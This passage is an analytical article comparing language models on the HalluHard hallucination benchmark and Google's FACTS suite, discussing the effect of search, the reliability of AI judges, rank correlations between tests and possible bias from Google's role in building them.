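It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medicine and research, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools, and 50 are modelled on California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers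 synchronized.

Another language model plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. The measure depends on whether the model cites sources for its factual claims as instructed, except in coding, where citations are less likely.

#### How the judge checks a citation

The judge picks out claims that come with a source, then searches for that source and reads it, including text in PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

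The *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, HalluHard's website, gives an example about SimpleQA. A model cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but writes that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires reference answers that do not change over time, so the claim is wrong. A judge that checked only whether the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted claims that the judge can verify. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of law, medicine and research, and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. In coding, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains any invented package, version, function or argument. The average over the four subjects therefore combines the share of hallucinated claims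 in three subjects with the share of failed answers in coding.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge on more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge matched the labels they agreed on 97.0% of the time for whether the source was right and 87.9% for whether its content supported the claim. SAFE, an older automatic checker that reads only the snippets shown in search results, matched 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time, so some of the disputed cases are hard for people too. The sample is small and covers only one subject, and the judge makes enough errors on content to matter for models with hallucination rates near 30%.

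The judge is also strict. In law, the models must give exact page references, and one wrong year or page number makes the claim a hallucination even if the legal rule is stated correctly. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it. The published hallucination rates are therefore higher than the share of claims that would mislead a reader about the law or the science. The strictness particularly hurts models without search, which have to recall page numbers from memory.

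#### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues ran search for two models. They left out search for Gemini because the judge could not open the links it returned. These are hallucination rates, in percent, from February 2026:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
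| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 46.0 | 70.0 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.1 | 93.5 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.9 | 95.0 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 | 31.7 | 61.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 80.1 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower rate without search, but Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower rate with it.

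Fan and colleagues report two kinds of failure separately for the research questions, and a short calculation shows where search helped. Let $H$ be the hallucination rate and $R$ the share of claims with a wrong reference. Since a claim fails if either its reference or its content fails, $H - R$ is the share of claims that cite a source correctly but misreport it. Among correctly cited claims, the share that misreport their source is

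$$\frac{H - R}{1 - R}.$$

| Model, research questions | Wrong reference (% of claims) | Right reference, unsupported content (% of claims) | Unsupported, among correctly cited claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 49 |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that don't exist or getting citation details wrong. But GPT-5.2-thinking still misreported what about half of its correctly cited papers said. This kind of error is arguably worse for the reader, because the link works and the title looks right.

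The gap between the two models may reflect the sources they used rather than more careful reading by Claude. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so GPT may have described papers from only an abstract or search snippet. An encyclopedia page is easier to read and report correctly, although a specialist might prefer the paper.

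#### Where search did not help

The rate was higher with search in two of the eight comparisons. GPT-5.2-thinking, at its default medium reasoning setting, rose from 33.5% to 35.6% in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 25.7% to 29.0% in coding.

Both increases are small enough to be chance. If every claim were independent, two runs of 1,500 claims could differ by up to about 3.4 points by chance, and two runs of 600 coding answers by about five. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the true margins are wider. Repeated runs without search also varied, with GLM-4.7 scoring from 64.6% to 69.4% in law depending on the temperature setting. For Claude, most of the increase came from Elixir, the least common of the four programming languages. If the questions were evenly divided between languages, 13 of the 20 additional failed answers were in Elixir.

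Search helped GPT-5.2-thinking a lot in medicine and research but not at all in law. One possible explanation is that the legal questions concern well-known rules and leading cases, which a model has seen many times in training and can cite from memory about as well as it can find them. Searching may then lead it to less familiar cases, or to add details that it has read only in a snippet. Under the strict rule on page references, each of those details would count against it. In coding, a longer answer with more library calls has more chances to fail, because one invented function fails the whole answer. Nobody has tested these explanations on the transcripts.

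Reasoning made a bigger difference than search to the hallucination rate in GPT-5.2's legal answers. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The number of distinct references rose from 647 to 920 with more reasoning, which created more opportunities for error and may be why the rate did not fall steadily.

#### Later answers and obscure facts

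Hallucination rates rose in later turns in law, medicine and research. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since they generate each answer with the whole conversation as input. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. That is evidence of some copying, but for most models the share is too low to explain much of the increase. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more specific details. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function.

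Fan and colleagues also ran a separate set of 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some asked about real but obscure artworks and papers, such as the dimensions of a painting shown at a local gallery. Others used the same wording for works that don't exist. The models abstained more on the invented works and made more errors on the real ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right. If so, models will be worst at detecting the need for a search on the questions where a search would help most.

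### Do closed-book scores still matter?

Some people argue that results without search are now of little practical interest. They are right when the task is to choose a product that always searches. Someone who wants to know how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 does not care whether the number came from the model's weights or from a web page. On SimpleQA, strong models come close to the maximum score when they can search. On HalluHard, search reversed the order of the two models, so a buyer who relied on closed-book results would have picked the one that does worse with search.

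The usual reply is that a model cannot look up every statement it makes. The ten answers that Fan and colleagues used to test their judge contained about 120 claims, or 12 each. If each claim took the three to five searches that models averaged per question on FACTS Search, checking one answer completely would take roughly 35 to 60 searches. The search fees would be small. The searches for judging all ten answers cost about 11 cents, and most of the expense came from the model that read the results. But the user would have to wait while the model read them, and in many conversations nobody would think the wait worthwhile.

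In practice a model searches for some things and relies on memory for the rest. If it searches for a share $s$ of its statements, its overall error rate is

$$E = s\,E_{\text{search}} + (1-s)\,E_{\text{memory}}.$$

Suppose a model with a search engine gets obscure questions wrong 5% of the time when it searches and 50% of the time when it answers from memory. If it searches for nine out of ten such questions, its overall error rate is 9.5%, and more than half of its errors come from the tenth it answers from memory. A model that skipped only the searches it didn't need would do much better, because its error rate on the questions it answered from memory would be far below 50%.

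That ability depends on the model's internal knowledge and on whether the model can identify what that knowledge covers. Internal knowledge also helps during the search, for example in choosing a name to search for or detecting that a page describes a different person. When a company blocks web access to protect confidential work, the model has only its internal knowledge.

So closed-book tests remain useful, but for an assistant with search, plain accuracy on them matters less than how often the model is wrong on the questions it chooses not to look up. The transcripts from a test like FACTS Search contain the information needed to calculate this error rate. Cheng and colleagues publish only the average number of searches, so their results do not separate answers that followed a search from those given from memory.

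## How models score on memory, document and search tests

A developer may need one model to answer from memory, from documents and from search results, so it helps to know whether a model that is good at one of these is also good at the others. Separate benchmarks make this hard to judge because each publisher picks its own models, dates and settings. The FACTS suite is more useful here because Cheng and colleagues ran the same 15 models on all of its tests.

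### The December 2025 results

The table below has eight of the 15 models. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model, December 2025 | Memory (%) | Document (%) | Search (%) | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 ± 1.8 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 83.8 ± 1.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 77.7 ± 1.6 | 61.8 |
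| Grok 4 | 58.6 ± 2.1 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 75.3 ± 1.8 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 57.1 ± 2.1 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 74.8 ± 2.0 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 73.2 ± 1.7 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 ± 2.0 | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 ± 1.5 | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 67.9 ± 1.9 | 45.9 |

The memory test is FACTS Parametric, which is closed-book. A few memory scores here differ by 0.1 from those in the paper's more detailed table. The FACTS Score is the average of the memory, document and search tests and a fourth test on images, which involves both recognising what a picture shows and remembering facts about it. No model scored above 46.9% on the image test.

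The same percentage means different things in different columns. The judges on the document test wrongly fail so many faithful answers that a perfectly faithful model would probably score only about 78%. A score of 69% is therefore much closer to the practical maximum on the document test than on the memory test. Comparing models within a column, or comparing a model's rank across columns, is safer than comparing percentages across columns.

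### Strengths that differ by source

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the memory and search tests and fourth on the document test. GPT-5 was the only other model in the top five on all three.

Claude 4.5 Opus was tenth on memory, with less than half of Gemini 3 Pro's score, but fifth on documents and sixth on search. Caution explains little of the low memory score, because the model abstained on only 14.0% of the memory questions and was right on just 35.5% of those it attempted. With search, it was right on 88.2% of its attempts, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6%, though it declined more questions than Gemini did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus were right slightly more often, on 89.7% and 88.9% of their attempts. With a search tool, Claude 4.5 Opus's poor recall was therefore much less of a handicap than its memory score suggests.

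GPT-5 mini had an even lower memory score, 16.0%, but for a different reason. It declined about two-thirds of the questions and was right on 49.6% of those it attempted. Those may have been the easier ones, so this does not show that it has more knowledge than Claude 4.5 Opus. It scored 58.3% with documents and 67.9% with search, ranking seventh on both tests. A small, cheap model that answers few questions correctly from memory can therefore still be a reasonable choice for answering from supplied or retrieved text.

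OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on memory and on search but second from last on documents, at 36.2%. GPT-5 recalls about as much as o3 but scored 69.6% on documents, while o4-mini has poor recall and scored even lower than o3, at 29.3%. So o3's low score can't be mainly due to good recall leading it to add remembered facts to its summaries, which the document test forbids. The cause may be something that o3 and o4-mini share, such as a style of answer that the judges often fail.

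A newer model can also improve on some tests and get worse on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory and 19.9 points higher on search, but 5.2 points lower on documents. Google DeepMind described the gains as error rates 35% lower on memory and 55% lower on search in its announcement of the results, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). Measured the same way, the error rate on documents rose by a fifth, from 25.8% to 31.0%. The announcement includes the document scores in a table but does not discuss the drop.

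The drop is larger than chance would easily explain, since the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 2.9 points. Part of it may still come from the judges. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be more likely to pass answers written in the style of its own generation of models. But Gemini 3 Pro's summaries were also rather unfaithful on Vectara's leaderboard, which used a different judge, and this suggests at least some of the weakness is real.

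### Do good scores go together?

A rank correlation measures how far two tests agree on the order of the models. One ranks the models from 1 to 15 on each test and takes $d$, the difference between a model's two ranks. For $n$ models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For o3, fourth on memory and fourteenth on documents, $d^2$ is 100. Over all 15 models the squares for those two tests add up to 402, so

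$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 402}{15 \times 224} \approx 0.28.$$

Cheng and colleagues do not publish these correlations, but they follow from the paper's main table. The second column of figures below leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Pair of tests | All 15 models | Without the two Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Memory and search | 0.23 | 0.47 |
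| Documents and search | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The first column suggests that a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another, but the evidence is limited because the sample has only 15 models. Even if the models were unrelated, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. All 15 come from four companies, and models from the same company share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

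The second column shows that the correlation between document and search scores depends heavily on two models. The two Gemini 2.5 models ranked first and second on documents but thirteenth and last on search, and removing them raises the correlation from almost nothing to 0.54. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because the two models were chosen for fitting the pattern worst. Still, there is reason to doubt their search scores, because the test-builders used Gemini models to filter the search questions.

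The paper gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet's search score as 74.5% in the main table and 69.8% in the detailed one, but using the lower figure changes each correlation by at most 0.01.

The individual gaps are better evidence than the correlations. Claude 4.5 Opus beat o3 by 26 points on documents but lost to it by 26 points on memory, and both gaps are many times larger than the margins of error. We therefore can't safely assume that a model with good recall will also be faithful to a document, whatever the true correlation is among all language models.

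### Subtracting the memory score from the search score

The difference between a model's search and memory scores does not measure the benefit of search. The difference is 51.9 points for GPT-5 mini, 7.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If these differences measured the benefit, Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain almost nothing from a search engine.

But the two tests use different questions, and the team chose the search questions to be hard to answer from memory. Without its search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have scored far below 63.2% on the search questions, which would mean that search helped it a great deal.

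Abstention also distorts the comparison. GPT-5 mini declined far fewer questions when it could search, so much of its apparent gain comes from attempting more of them. The scores don't show how many more questions it would have got right from memory if it had guessed instead of declining.

Nor can one subtract the document column from the others, because it measures support from a text rather than truth.

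### What the average hides

The FACTS Score weights its four tests equally. o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have nearly equal scores, at 52.0 and 51.3, but Claude is clearly the better choice for summarising contracts, and o3 is better for answering trivia without search.

Equal weights also don't give the tests equal influence on the ranking. The 15 memory scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while the search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%, so a model can gain or lose far more on memory. The FACTS Score has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the memory score, 0.52 with the document score and 0.37 with the search score. Each correlation is somewhat inflated because the test is part of the average, but the differences between them are large. Someone who picks a model by its FACTS Score is mostly picking it for its memory, which matters least in a product that always retrieves documents or searches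 the web.

The choice of tests affects close rankings too. Without the image test, GPT-5 averages 67.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.1, so they swap second and third place. Grok 4, which scored only 25.7% on images, trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by about four points instead of more than eight.

A buyer can weight the average to match how a product will be used. If nine in ten requests concern supplied documents and the rest need a search, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 73.2, Gemini 3 Pro 70.5 and o3 40.1. But the average still treats all errors alike, and a wrong answer from memory may do more harm than an unsupported sentence in a summary that the user can check.

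### Google's part in building the tests

Google built the suite and used its own models to help write, filter and grade the questions. A Google model also has the highest FACTS Score. Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the evaluations, so they are not independent of Google.

The effects don't all run in the same direction:

| Step | Google's role | Likely effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the memory answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them using search | Favours Gemini | Three people checked each question and answer |
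| Grading memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every answer three times | May favour Gemini | A panel of three companies' models gave the same ranking |
| Filtering search questions | The team removed questions that certain Gemini models could answer | Counts against Gemini, especially older models | None needed for a claim that Gemini leads |
| Grading search | Gemini 2.0 Flash compared answers with a key | May favour Gemini | None reported |
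| Grading documents | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 shared the work | May favour Google's and OpenAI's models | Comparison with human ratings of 320 answers |

Using Gemini to draft the memory answers is the hardest of these to correct for afterwards. Human checkers could remove wrong answers, but they could not restore good questions that the team had dropped because Wikipedia did not support Gemini's draft. If Gemini finds answers more easily when it can already partly recall them, the remaining questions disproportionately cover facts it can recall.

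Grading is less of a concern on the memory and search tests, because the judge only has to compare a short answer with a reference. For the memory test, the team also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and found the same trends and ranking as with Gemini alone. Gemini still gave a third of the panel's grades, and the panel had no Claude model, so the match is good but incomplete evidence against bias towards particular models.

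The bias from these steps is unlikely to explain Gemini 3 Pro's first place on memory. The model scored 17.8 points higher than third-place Grok 4, and it also had the highest accuracy in late 2025 on AA-Omniscience, which a separate company runs. The size of its lead is less certain. On search, Gemini 3 Pro came first despite filters that worked against Gemini models, which makes that result more convincing. The same filters may exaggerate its improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, if 2.5 Pro shares more knowledge than 3 Pro does with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the last filter.

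The document test is the most exposed to judging errors, since a judge has to assess a whole long answer. The two judges ranked second and third of the 15 models on this test, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may have favoured their own style, or they may simply be good at the task. The comparison with human ratings shows how often the judges are wrong overall. To detect favouritism, one would need those errors broken down by the company whose model wrote the answer, which Cheng and colleagues do not provide.

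Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash passed ten percentage points more of the Gemini models' answers than it should have. Its verdicts make up half of the document score, so this would raise those models' scores by about five points. Without those points, Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 69.2%, still well ahead of Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro would score 64.0%, and its lead over Claude would be within the margin of error.

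### Scores published since December 2025

Newer FACTS results are scattered and mostly incomplete. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a third-party tracker, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.9% on memory and 85.6% on search, both slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's December scores. It listed GPT-5.2 first on documents, at 76.2%.

The tracker also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview an overall score of 67.7, about a point below its predecessor's. If all three figures are right, its document and image scores add up to 106.3, compared with 115.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The best image score on the leaderboard was 46.9%, so the model's document score was at least 59.5%. If it matched Gemini 3 Pro on images, its document score would be about 60%, continuing the decline from 74.2% to 69.0%.

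That estimate depends on the memory score, on which the tracker's reports are inconsistent. A later issue of The Aggregate Digest listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on memory, with 63.2%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored below that, its document score must have been at least 75%, and there was no decline. The higher memory figure is more plausible, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 76.4%, and DeepSeek's report gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar result on SimpleQA Verified. Still, the inconsistency makes the tracker a weak basis for any conclusion about document scores.

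Google's own later figures are overall scores only. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card from March, compares six smaller models:

| Model, March 2026 | FACTS Score | SimpleQA Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 42.1 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.7 | 9.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 18.6 | 5.5 |
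| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17.9 | 11.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored well above Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA Verified, which tests only memory, but almost ten points below it on the FACTS Score. It probably did worse on documents, search or images, though the overall score doesn't show which.

These scores are hard to combine with the December ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.4 in both sets, while GPT-5 mini fell from 45.9 to 33.7. According to the evaluation notes, Google computed all of the card's FACTS scores itself. The drop may come from a different reasoning setting, a changed version of the model or more refusals, and it doesn't necessarily mean that Google treated a competitor unfairly. But it widens the gap between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4.5 to 16.7 points, so which publication the scores come from matters more here than most differences between models.

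The scores Google published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 were closer to the December results. Kellogg (2025) transcribed them as 70.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.8 for GPT-5.1 and 50.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four are 1.3 to 1.7 points above the December figures, and the models rank in the same order.

Google has since stopped reporting FACTS scores in some of its main comparisons. Google DeepMind's May model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), has no FACTS scores in its results table. The company's product page for Gemini 4 compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on coding, computer use, long documents and science, but includes no FACTS score or other separate factuality test.

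The December 2025 table still seems to be the latest that covers many models on memory, document use and search, and every model in it now has a successor. AA-Omniscience has current memory scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Readers would have to run the public FACTS questions on those two models to find out how faithfully they use a document or how well they search, and treat the results as separate from Kaggle's.
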